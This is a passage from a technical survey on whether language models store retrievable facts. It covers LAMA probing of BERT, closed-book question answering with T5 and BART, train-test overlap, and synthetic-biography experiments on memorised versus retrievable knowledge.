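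When BERT-large answered wrongly, it often ranked the correct word close to the top. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, a close second. Across T-REx, the correct word was among its top ten for about 60% of the facts. BERT-large did better on facts whose object occurs often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject occurs often. This would be unexpected if it had mainly stored facts about particular subjects. Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without having "understood" the sentences.

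### BERT and the extractor had not read the same text

Petroni and colleagues state that they did not compare how well the two methods capture knowledge from a given body of text. BERT was trained on billions of words, in which a fact may occur many times. The extractor processed far less text, but its sentences had been selected because they contained the answers. To check whether BERT's advantage came from the amount of text, the researchers gave the extractor an additional corpus, WikiText-103, and saw no significant change. This only partly answers the question, because WikiText-103 has 103 million words, about 3% of BERT's training text.

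Cheng, Hosseini and Steedman (2023), in *Complementary Roles of Inference and Language Models in QA*, came closer to giving both methods the same text. They ran a pipeline with coreference resolution, a semantic parser and entity linking over all 5.4 million articles of English Wikipedia, which yielded about 158 million triples. The pipeline had no oracle and no list of relevant sentences. Its text still differed from BERT's training data, because it included no books and its copy of Wikipedia was from 2021.

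| System, without access to the text | Google-RE precision | Google-RE recall | Google-RE F-score | T-REx F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia triples | 58.8 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia triples with inference | 41.7 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 35.1 |
| BERT-large | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 59.1 |

A language model fills every blank, so its precision and recall are equal. The triple store returned nothing for most Google-RE questions but was right more than half the time when it did answer. Which one scores higher therefore depends on how the metric treats a missing answer. LAMA counts it as wrong, which would give the triples 8.5 and BERT-large 10.5 on Google-RE. The F-score penalizes a missing answer less than a wrong one, and by that measure the triples lead on Google-RE and trail slightly on T-REx.

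Some answers were missed because the stored relation was worded differently from the one in the question. From the sentence "Amon Bazira was assassinated in Kenya", the parser stores (Amon Bazira, be assassinated in, Kenya), so a lookup for where Bazira died finds nothing. Cheng and colleagues added an entailment graph, a network of rules such as "be assassinated in" implies "die in", which software had learned from 550,000 news articles. If a lookup fails, the system tries relations that imply the one in the question. This doubled recall on Google-RE but lowered precision by 17 points.

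GPT-3.5, a much larger model, beat the plain triples on both sets, but it was also trained on far more text, so its lead doesn't show whether weights or triples keep more of Wikipedia. The best results came from looking up each fact in the triples first and using a model only when they had no answer. With GPT-3.5 as the fallback, the F-score on Google-RE rose to 26.0. For T-REx, Cheng and colleagues report 64.7 with BERT-large as the fallback. That figure is hard to believe, because it is almost the sum of the separate scores (35.1 and 31.5) and would mean that BERT-large and the triples almost never got the same fact right.

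The triples' advantage was clearest for rare entities. Cheng and colleagues compared the 5% of Google-RE questions whose entities appear least often in a news corpus with the 5% whose entities appear most often. BERT-large scored 6.7 on the rare group and 11.2 on the common group, while the triples scored 15.1 and 14.7. One would expect this because a triple store needs only one mention of a fact.

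Cheng and colleagues also gave the systems the Wikipedia passage that states each fact. With this context, BERT-large rose from 10.5 to 78.0 on Google-RE, so it could find most answers in the passages even though it usually could not produce them from its weights. The triple method with inference reached only 29.6 with the same passages because its extractor missed many facts that a language model could find in the text.

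### Guessing from names and from common answers

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) suspected that BERT often answered LAMA questions by guessing from names. BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

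To measure the effect, they created LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") by applying two filters to the questions:

- **String filter.** This removes questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. It deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
- **Person-name filter.** For each part of a person's name, the researchers had BERT complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer to the original question was among the top three words, they deleted that question. This affected 58% of the questions about native languages.

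Averaged over the Google-RE and T-REx relations, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the string filter and to 23.0% after both filters. The same average for the oracle extractor, using its original scores, is about 32%. Its triples depend much less on revealing names, so it would probably have scored well above BERT-large on the filtered questions, but Poerner and colleagues retested only language models.

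The filter may delete facts that BERT has stored, because a fact can be both stored and easy to guess. For example, BERT may well have learned from Wikipedia that Marais spoke French, but the filter deletes that question. Even with the filter, BERT-large kept three quarters of its score.

The remaining score includes answers that are right only because they are common. On T-REx, 60% of the native-language answers are French, and 72% of the places in the questions about continents are in Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues report that the frequency baseline scores 23.8% on the filtered T-REx questions, compared with 21.8% for BERT-base with the original templates.

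Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, removed this advantage with a new test set, WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as T-REx, but within each relation every answer occurs equally often. BERT-large's P@1 was 30.4% on the original facts and 16.5% on the new ones. Its predictions were still concentrated on a few answers, with the top five for a relation making up 52% of them on average, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the WIKI-UNI questions. Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, leaving sentences such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT-large's answers correlated above 0.6 with its distribution when the subject was included. They call this "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the answer and the subject has only a small effect.

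Even so, BERT-large did more than repeat frequent answers. The frequency baseline would score about 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT-large's score. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, found a similar gap when they rescored the original T-REx facts so that each distinct answer counted equally. The frequency baseline dropped from 22.0% to 2.2%, but BERT-large dropped only from 32.3% to 25.7%. Neither adjustment removes names that hint at the answer, so some of BERT-large's remaining score still comes from guessing.

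### The wording of the question

Petroni and colleagues used one template per relation and described their scores as a lower bound on the models' knowledge. They defended using a single template by pointing out that a knowledge base also accepts only one form of each question.

Jiang and colleagues tried to raise the lower bound with better templates. They collected phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known triple, and paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then chose the best candidates using a separate set of Wikidata triples.

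BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.3% to 39.4% with the best single template for each relation. A weighted combination of templates reached 43.9%, ten points above the oracle extractor. Counting a fact as known whenever any template produced it gave 56.1%, though this also counts lucky guesses. Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" added 60 points for that relation, and replacing "plays in" with "plays at" added 23 points for players' positions.

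But some of the better templates work for the wrong reason. Cao and colleagues found that BERT correctly predicted where people worked 40% of the time with the template "x was born in y", compared with 11% for "x used to work in y". The birth template leads BERT towards the cities that are common answers in the test set. Similarly, "x returned to y" did better than a template about citizenship on questions about citizenship.

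Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the gain from template tuning comes from patterns in the training triples. Their method, OptiPrompt, takes tuning further by replacing the words of a template with vectors and training them while BERT's own weights stay fixed. It raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 48.6%. It also got some answers right when BERT's weights were random. A random network has no knowledge, so the tuned template must have learned those patterns from the training triples.

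The researchers therefore split the T-REx facts into two groups. A fact was "easy" if at least one of three simple models could predict it after training on other triples, and "hard" if none could.

| Template for BERT-base | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best single template of Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

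On the hard facts, the templates of Jiang and colleagues added only 1.3 points, while OptiPrompt added 8.7. The original templates seem to understate what BERT can recall, but by much less than the overall gains. Some hard facts may also be predictable from patterns that the three simple models missed.

Wording is a problem for triples too, as the entailment graph of Cheng and colleagues shows. Tuning the questions for the model while keeping exact lookups for the triple store biases the comparison towards the model.

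### Retests with complete lists of answers

Every LAMA query calls for exactly one word as its answer. A knowledge base needs the full list of a country's neighbours, or an empty list if the country is an island. Later tests require such lists, including a dataset from the 2022 LM-KBC challenge, a competition in building knowledge bases from language models. *Textual Entailment for Effective Triple Validation in Object Prediction* (García-Silva, Berrío and Gómez-Pérez, 2024) compares BERT-large with two systems that extract answers from text, using the dataset's 12 relations.

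BERT-large filled in blanks, and the researchers kept only the words it predicted with confidence above a threshold. The relation extractor REBEL and a question-answering model read short passages that a web search had returned for each question. The researchers measured each system's F1 score, first with only its settings tuned and then after further training on increasing numbers of examples.

| Training examples per relation (average) | BERT-large | REBEL (relation extractor) | Question-answering model |
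|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 31.8 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 40.6 | 38.5 |
| 8 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 16 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| 80 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 47.3 |

BERT-large scored higher than REBEL with few or no examples and lower with the full training set. Between the last two rows, REBEL improved by 5 points and BERT-large got worse by 5.5, possibly because the additional training overwrote facts it had learned in pretraining. If BERT-large had stayed at 46.9, REBEL would have led by only 1.3 points.

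REBEL's starting score is also low because its fixed list of relations has no relation for cause of death. Both extraction systems read passages at question time, so this experiment compares knowledge in weights with open-book extraction.

As in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, text and weights worked better together. García-Silva and colleagues used another model to check whether web passages supported BERT-large's answers. This raised precision from 68.1% to as much as 83.6%, and F1 from 43.2 to as much as 48.6, without further training of either model.

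BERT is small by current standards, and larger models do better on such lists. In the 2023 challenge, according to LM-KBC's *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models*, a BERT-based system won the small-model track with an F1 of 0.323, while the winner of the open track, which used large language models, scored 0.701. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the tracks had different rules and only the small-model track is known to have barred supporting sentences.

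The 2026 edition is strictly closed-book. AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically, allows any openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters in total and tests six relations. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, entered a system based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it scored 0.62 on the test set. The wording of the question still affected results on the validation set, where direct questions gave an F1 of 0.43 and instructions to reason step by step, tailored to each relation, gave 0.65.

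The scores varied widely by relation. They were 0.95 for a country's bordering countries, 0.77 for the area of a place, 0.53 for the city where a person died, 0.37 for the winners of an award and 0.23 for the capacity of a stadium. The model often confused a stadium with a larger one of a similar name in the same city. On the validation set, it scored zero for award winners when it had to list them all at once and 0.25 when each question covered one period.

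## Answering without the documents (T5 and BART)

LAMA tested whether models could fill in one missing word at a time. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues used full questions, such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", that a model has to answer in its own words. They called this task closed-book question answering. They tested T5, which Google had released in 2019, and its largest version did about as well as some systems that searched Wikipedia for every answer.

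Roberts and colleagues did not control what T5 had read about any particular question. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, trained a smaller model, BART, on passages they had chosen, checked which facts it could reproduce, and then asked it questions. Current models are far larger than T5 or BART, but researchers still run similar experiments.

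### How T5 learned

T5 has two connected networks. One reads an input text and the other writes an output text one token at a time. T5 can therefore give answers of any length, whereas LAMA limited BERT to single-token answers.

Google pretrained T5 mainly on C4, a large collection of web pages. Software deleted 15% of the tokens in each text at random and put a marker in place of each run of deleted tokens. The model then had to write out the missing words. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". If "for inviting" and "last" are deleted, the input reads "Thank you ___ me to your party ___ week". Grammar and context are enough to fill many such blanks, but a model can reliably fill a blank after "Marta Oliveira, born in" only if it has stored the fact.

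Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned T5 on questions and answers from Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. WebQuestions contains search-engine queries whose answers are entities in the knowledge base Freebase, and TriviaQA's questions come from quiz websites. The datasets supply documents with many of the questions, but the researchers discarded them, so T5 saw only a question and learned to write its answer. Accuracy on held-out questions usually stopped rising after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps. This suggests that T5 mostly learned how to respond to questions using facts it had already stored, although repeated questions in the datasets could also explain the result.

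Roberts and colleagues gave some versions of T5 another 100,000 steps of training on Wikipedia sentences between pretraining and fine-tuning. The method came from *REALM* (2020), which describes a system that learns to search Wikipedia while it learns to fill in blanks. To make the blanks require knowledge of the world, REALM's developers used software to find names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", and deleted only those.

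### Scores rise with the size of the model

The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

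A fiftyfold increase in model size added 21 points on TriviaQA but fewer than 7 on Natural Questions. TriviaQA scores may be higher partly because of how answers are scored. Lewis and colleagues report that TriviaQA questions have an average of 13.7 reference answers, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so a correct answer that is worded differently is less likely to be marked wrong on TriviaQA.

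The extra training on names and dates added 10 points on TriviaQA, and Roberts and colleagues checked whether this gain came just from training on more Wikipedia text. They continued T5's ordinary training, which puts blanks in random places, on Wikipedia articles and saw virtually no change. They also tried random blanks on the same Wikipedia sentences used for the names and dates and found no significant gain. So the choice of blanks mattered more than the additional text. Some of the gain may come from practice in producing names and dates, which are also the usual answers to trivia questions.

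Training T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone gave much worse results, even after a trillion tokens. Roberts and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia is so small that T5 fitted its exact wording too closely. Every answer in Natural Questions comes from Wikipedia, so this version of T5 had read the relevant text many times and still could not answer well.

### Comparison with systems that search Wikipedia

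In early 2020, T5's competitors were mostly open-book systems that searched Wikipedia and extracted an answer from the passages they found. Roberts and colleagues list the scores of several such systems. The last row of this table gives the score of a second 11-billion-parameter T5, which Google had pretrained only on unlabelled text.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development set) |
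|---|---|---|---|
| ORQA (search) | 33.3 | 36.4 | 47.1 |
| REALM (search) | 40.4 | 40.7 | – |
| DPR (search) | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |
| T5-11B with extra training | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Second 11-billion T5 with extra training | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 |

T5 scored highest on WebQuestions by less than half a point, but on Natural Questions it trailed the best search system by more than 6 points. On TriviaQA, T5 was 6 to 7 points behind DPR on the development set, which both systems answered. Their test scores, 60.5% for T5 and 57.9% for DPR, are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions.

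Roberts and colleagues also tried a harder version of Natural Questions, in which a system must give every correct answer, such as all four members of the Beatles. Almost all the competing systems received the gold context. The best of them found 51.9% of the answers, compared with 36.2% for T5.

The search systems were also much smaller. REALM has 330 million parameters, about a thirtieth of T5-11B, and beat it on both Natural Questions and WebQuestions by reading five passages per question from a collection of 13 million. Roberts and colleagues reply that searching a large collection and reading long passages also takes a lot of computation, and that T5 skips both steps. They concede that a search system, unlike T5, can show where its answer came from.

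The T5 results showed that a model's weights can hold enough facts to compete with document search. The comparison between weights and documents was not fair, though, because T5 had been trained on a large part of the web and the search systems had only Wikipedia. None of the systems in the table answered from triples.

### Marking the wrong answers by hand

Roberts and colleagues reread 150 of T5's rejected answers, all from Natural Questions. Twenty were right but phrased differently from the reference answer. For example, T5 gave an actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the reference had Kate Mulgrew. Another 20 were right but missing from the reference list. In 17 cases the question had no fixed answer. Asked for the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, T5 answered James Brokenshire and the reference answer was Karen Bradley, both of whom had held the post.

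After removing the unanswerable questions and crediting correct answers that exact match had marked wrong, Roberts and colleagues estimated T5's accuracy at 57.8%, more than 20 points above its exact-match score. The estimate comes from a sample of 150, so it could be off by a few points. It is also not comparable with DPR's 41.5%, because the researchers did not regrade any search system's answers. They expect search systems to lose fewer points over wording, since these systems copy their answers from text, but still to lose some.

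### Test answers that also occur in the training questions

A more serious objection is that T5 may have learned many of its answers during fine-tuning. Lewis and colleagues, who counted the repeated questions and answers discussed earlier, also examined how much the repeats contributed to each system's score. They checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset by hand for near-duplicates in the training set. For example, the test question "Who plays Max voice in A Goofy Movie" closely matches a training question that asks who "does" the voice. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

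They then divided the test questions into three groups: those with a near-duplicate in the training set, those whose answer appears there only with a different question, and those with neither. The T5 model here is the 11-billion-parameter version with the extra training, and the "nearest question" program returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| Dataset and system | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
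|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | | |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| DPR (search) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| **WebQuestions** | | | | |
| T5-11B | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| BART | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Nearest question | 26.4 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| DPR (search) | 42.4 | 74.1 | 39.8 | 22.2 |

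T5 beat DPR on the repeated questions in both datasets. On new questions with new answers, DPR scored twice as high as T5 on Natural Questions and about the same on WebQuestions. Every system did worse on these questions than on the others, partly because their answers are rarer. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear in a training set, so they are seldom new.

The overlap therefore explains much of T5's score but not all of it. A program that had only memorised the training questions would get nothing right in the third group, where T5 got 22% right on WebQuestions. The gains from size are harder to judge because Lewis and colleagues broke down the scores of only the largest T5. Some of its lead over the smaller versions may come from a better memory for training questions.

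BART's scores are much closer to those of the nearest-question program. Wang and colleagues found that 604 of BART's 609 correct answers on WebQuestions were also answers to training questions. The other five combined words from training answers with words from the question. Only 59.3% of the reference answers occur in training, so about 360 of BART's correct answers would have been repeats if it had been equally accurate on all questions, whether or not their answers occurred in training. Most of its wrong answers were also training answers, as were 88.5% of its answers overall. BART may still have known some of those 604 facts from pretraining.

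### Teaching BART a set of passages

To remove this shortcut, Wang and colleagues turned to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. In their version, 1% of the test questions have a near-duplicate in the training set, and 24% of the test answers appear there. After fine-tuning on SQuAD's questions and answers, BART scored 1.5%, compared with 30.0% on WebQuestions. Training it on all the SQuAD passages before fine-tuning raised the score only to 1.8%. Some SQuAD questions are hard to answer without the passage because their writers had it in front of them, but BART's scores are too low for that to be the main reason.

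The researchers then broke the task into four stages, modelled on a school class.

1. **Reading.** BART trains on a set of passages. Software hides 30% of the tokens in each passage at random, and BART has to restore the whole passage.
2. **Reciting.** BART sees the same passages with gaps where the answers to the SQuAD questions should be. For the question "What year did BSkyB acquire Sky Italia?", the gap replaces "2014" in the sentence about the acquisition.
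3. **Practice.** BART trains on questions and answers about most of the passages, without the passages.
4. **Exam.** BART answers new questions about the remaining passages, which it has also read.

In the recitation test, BART gets credit for filling a gap only if it also reproduces the words that follow, either up to the next gap or for ten tokens. A copy of BART with random weights scored zero, so guessing does not help.

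### Reciting fails as the passages accumulate

| Passages read | Reciting before reading (%) | Reciting after reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 87.3 |
| 160 | 5.2 | 72.6 |
| 547 | 3.6 | 66.3 |
| 1,094 | 3.2 | 34.3 |
| 6,020 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

After reading 20 passages, BART restored seven out of eight answers. After reading 6,020, it did barely better than before. Reading all 20,279 raised its score from 2.2% to 2.7%.

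Wang and colleagues describe this as forgetting, in which later passages overwrite earlier ones in the same weights. Their test cannot confirm that, because they examined BART only after it had read everything. A passage that BART had learned and then lost would look the same as one it had never learned properly. Both are equally bad for someone who wants to keep the contents of 6,000 articles.

A triple store should not lose facts in this way, since adding a row leaves the existing rows unchanged. But entity linking gets harder as the store grows, because more of the names in it are similar. Wang and colleagues did not extract triples from their passages, so they did not measure how many of the same facts a store would have kept.

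### What BART could recite but not answer

For the exam, the researchers used only the three smallest sets, where BART could still recite most of the answers. They marked it both by exact match and by hand, because BART sometimes wrote "10th" where the reference had "10th century". The table gives the hand-marked scores.

| Passages read | Exam questions | Reciting before practice (%) | Exam without reading (%) | Exam after reading (%) |
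|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| 160 | 93 | 72.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 547 | 306 | 66.3 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

The 30% in the first row is 3 correct answers out of 10, which is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The larger sets are better evidence. After training on 547 passages, BART could reproduce two thirds of the answers but got only 21 of 306 exam questions right, about 6 more than a copy of BART that had not been trained on the passages.

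One passage contains the words "Southern California, often abbreviated SoCal", but BART answered "Southern California" when asked for the abbreviation. It also dated the emergence of the Normans' separate identity to the 20th century instead of the 10th.

Wang and colleagues consider two explanations. Either BART still has the facts after training on the questions but fails to recall them when asked, or the training damages them. To test for damage, they had BART recite the passages again after this training. Its score fell from 87.3% to 2.8% for 20 passages, from 72.6% to 10.9% for 160, and from 66.3% to 2.4% for 547. However, BART had just learned to respond to every input with a few words, so it may have kept the facts and lost only the habit of writing out passages.

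Reciting is also easier for a model trained to fill in gaps. The passage supplies all the words around the missing answer, in the order BART learned them, while a question supplies only a few, often rearranged. The next section covers later experiments with invented biographies, which show in more detail why a model can repeat a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it.

### Two partial remedies

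As a first remedy, Wang and colleagues put one pair of tags around every passage and another around every question, with matching tags on the outputs, to show BART which task it was doing. This protected some of its ability to recite. After practice, the reciting score was 5.7% with tags and 2.8% without them for 20 passages, 51.4% and 10.9% for 160 passages, and 16.2% and 2.4% for 547 passages.

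The second remedy was to train BART to respond to each practice question with the relevant passage, then a marker, then the answer. BART still had to produce the passage from its weights, so the test remained closed-book. When asked about the abbreviation, it now wrote "Southern California, often abbreviated SoCal, is" and then answered "SoCal".

| Passages read | Exam, no remedy (%) | With tags (%) | Passage written first (%) | Both (%) |
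|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 160 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 547 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

With 160 passages, writing the passage first raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 19 out of 93. It also brought some wrong answers closer to the correct ones. When people compared the outputs for that set, they found those written with the passage first more relevant to the correct answer in 30.2% of cases, and those written without it more relevant in 16.6%.

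With tags and 160 passages, BART could still recite about half of the answers after practice, yet it answered only a tenth of the exam questions. Damage during practice cannot explain that difference, so most of it must come from a failure to reach facts that BART still had. Writing the passage first helped, which also supports this explanation. Even with both remedies, BART answered about one in eight questions on 547 passages, although the version with tags could recite 59.5% of the answers before practice.

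BART's architecture does not seem to explain its low scores. GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right, went through the same reading and practice and scored 0%, 1.1% and 1.0% on the three exams by exact match, compared with 10.0%, 3.2% and 2.3% for BART.

### The same tests with later models

Larger models answer many more questions closed-book. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on TriviaQA and 57.0% on Natural Questions. Their scoring is looser than exact match, because a second model picks the answer out of the response, and the phrase it picks counts as correct if it contains any reference answer. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, scored 60.1% on TriviaQA under this rule and 36.5% by exact match, so GPT-5.2's figures cannot be compared directly with T5's.

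Learning a new passage by training on its text alone is still hard. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions about SQuAD passages. The model answered 32.7% of the questions without any extra training and 33.5% after training on the relevant passage. A fresh copy of the model was trained on each passage, so training on other passages could not have overwritten it. When the model first wrote out statements that follow from the passage and trained on those too, the score rose to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning had taught it to write more useful statements, the score reached 47.0%. Later methods that train on much more text written about each document go further, as the section on EntiGraph and Active Reading describes.

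Learning passages one after another still causes forgetting. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model on statements about 100 SQuAD passages in sequence, and questioned it both immediately after each passage and at the end. Testing at both points separates learning from forgetting, which the BART experiment could not do. With the method of Zweiger and colleagues, accuracy was 13.7% immediately after each passage and 1.3% at the end. Before this training, the model had scored 28.2%, so the sequence of updates destroyed knowledge it already had. A new method, in which the model learns to choose which of its layers to update, scored 35.4% immediately and 20.5% at the end, which is still lower than the untrained model's score.

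Just as BART writes out the passage first, some modern models reason before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning helped even with simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain. But the model has to recall those facts from its own weights, and when some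 of them were false, its final answer was more likely to be false too.

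## Memorised but not retrievable (synthetic biographies)

Wang and colleagues could only partly explain why BART reproduced two thirds of the answers in its passages and then failed their closed-book test. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, studied the same gap with more control. They invented 100,000 people, trained language models from scratch on their biographies, and varied how the biographies were written. The models memorised the text almost perfectly each time, but the share of questions they could answer ranged from less than 5% to more than 96%.

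### The invented people and the test

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. Software picks the first five at random, independently of each other and of the name. The employer's city is where the company has its headquarters. A biography has one sentence for each attribute, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and software builds each sentence from one of about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the sentences always follow the order above.

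The main model used the GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, and went through the biographies 540 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it by exact match on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had read the test group's biographies but had never seen a question about anyone in that group.

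Like the invented events of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, invented people rule out the leaks that affected earlier tests. The researchers controlled all the training text, so it could not contain a test question or a paraphrase of one. The names give no hints about the answers, unlike many names in LAMA. Remembering one person's university does not help with another's, and a guessed university would be right once in 300 attempts. The one exception to this poor guessing rate is the employer's city, where always answering New York would score 13.7%.

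### One biography or five

The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for people whose questions the model had not seen.

| Text used in pretraining | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7 |
| One biography per person, shuffled sentences | 4.4 |
| Five biographies, reworded, fixed order | 41 |
| Five biographies, same wording, shuffled each time | 70 |
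| Five biographies, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |
| One biography, fixed order, with questions mixed into pretraining | 86.6 |

After reading one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy when given the preceding text. It still failed nearly all questions except those about birth dates, where it scored 33%. Birth date is the only attribute that directly follows the name in the fixed order. Guessing New York for the employer's city could account for about 2 points of the 9.7% overall accuracy.

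A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Wang and colleagues had suspected that training on questions damages the knowledge a model gained from reading, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and trains small additions to them. Accuracy improved only slightly, so damage during fine-tuning cannot be the main cause of the failure.

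In the last row of the table, the model trained from the start on the biographies together with questions about half of the people. It first learned facts about those people from the questions, then connected these facts to the biographies, and only later could answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The result also depended on questions making up about 80% of the training text. They note that only 2% of the training text of Llama, Meta's open language model, came from the question site StackExchange.

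Rewording some people's biographies also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats. Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the model needs varied text of a similar kind.

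### Where the model keeps a fact

In the basic version, the sentence about Anya's employer always follows her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The date, city and university have about 4 billion possible combinations, so among 100,000 people they identify a person almost as reliably as the name does. The training loss is therefore just as low if the model predicts "Meta Platforms" from those details as it is if the model predicts it from "Anya Briar Forger". But a question contains only the name, so a model that relies on the other details can't answer it. When the sentences come in varied orders and wordings, the name is the only clue that is always present.

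Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from the vector a network computes at some point in a text. They froze the trained model, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents input words, and ran biographies through it. Just before each of the six attributes, they trained a probe to predict all six from the model's vector.

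With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. The model could produce the employer only once it had the surrounding text. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the model had attached the facts to the person's name, and probes for all six attributes were nearly 100% accurate before the biography had mentioned any of them.

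The researchers also trained a probe on the vector the model produced when given only a person's full name. Across the versions of the biographies, this probe's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. More flexible probes, which might detect information stored in a form too complicated for a simple classifier, did not do significantly better.

If the biographies vary only partly, the model can link some facts to other details instead of the person. When the university sentence always came before the major sentence but the order otherwise varied, probes predicted the major much better after the text had mentioned the university. Even with good variety, the employer's city was the hardest attribute to retrieve, because the model could link it to the company instead of the person.

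### Why BERT-type models did worse

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that reads in both directions is less sensitive to the order of sentences. They changed their GPT-2 model so that each word could draw on the words on both sides, and trained it by hiding 15% of the words, much as BERT was trained. They trained it for twice as long as the ordinary model, and at test time they even told it how many tokens each answer had.

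The model did well on birth dates and majors but badly on the other attributes, even with reworded biographies. When it has to restore the hidden word "Platforms", the neighbouring word "Meta" is a better clue than the person's name, and "WA" is similarly a clue to "Bellevue". The model learns these links between words, so training does little to tie the whole phrase to the person. Birth dates avoid this problem because the month, day and year are independent, and many majors are a single word.

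LAMA accepted only single-token answers. BERT-type models store facts with such answers best, so LAMA may have overstated how well BERT would do on facts in general.

### Finding a person from an attribute

In the tests so far, a question gave the name and asked for an attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, asked for the name instead. Accuracy was close to zero even on the easiest of their ten question types, which gave all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name. It did not improve when they reworded the biographies, shuffled their sentences, repeated the full name in every sentence, mixed the questions into pretraining, or used larger models and 5 million people.

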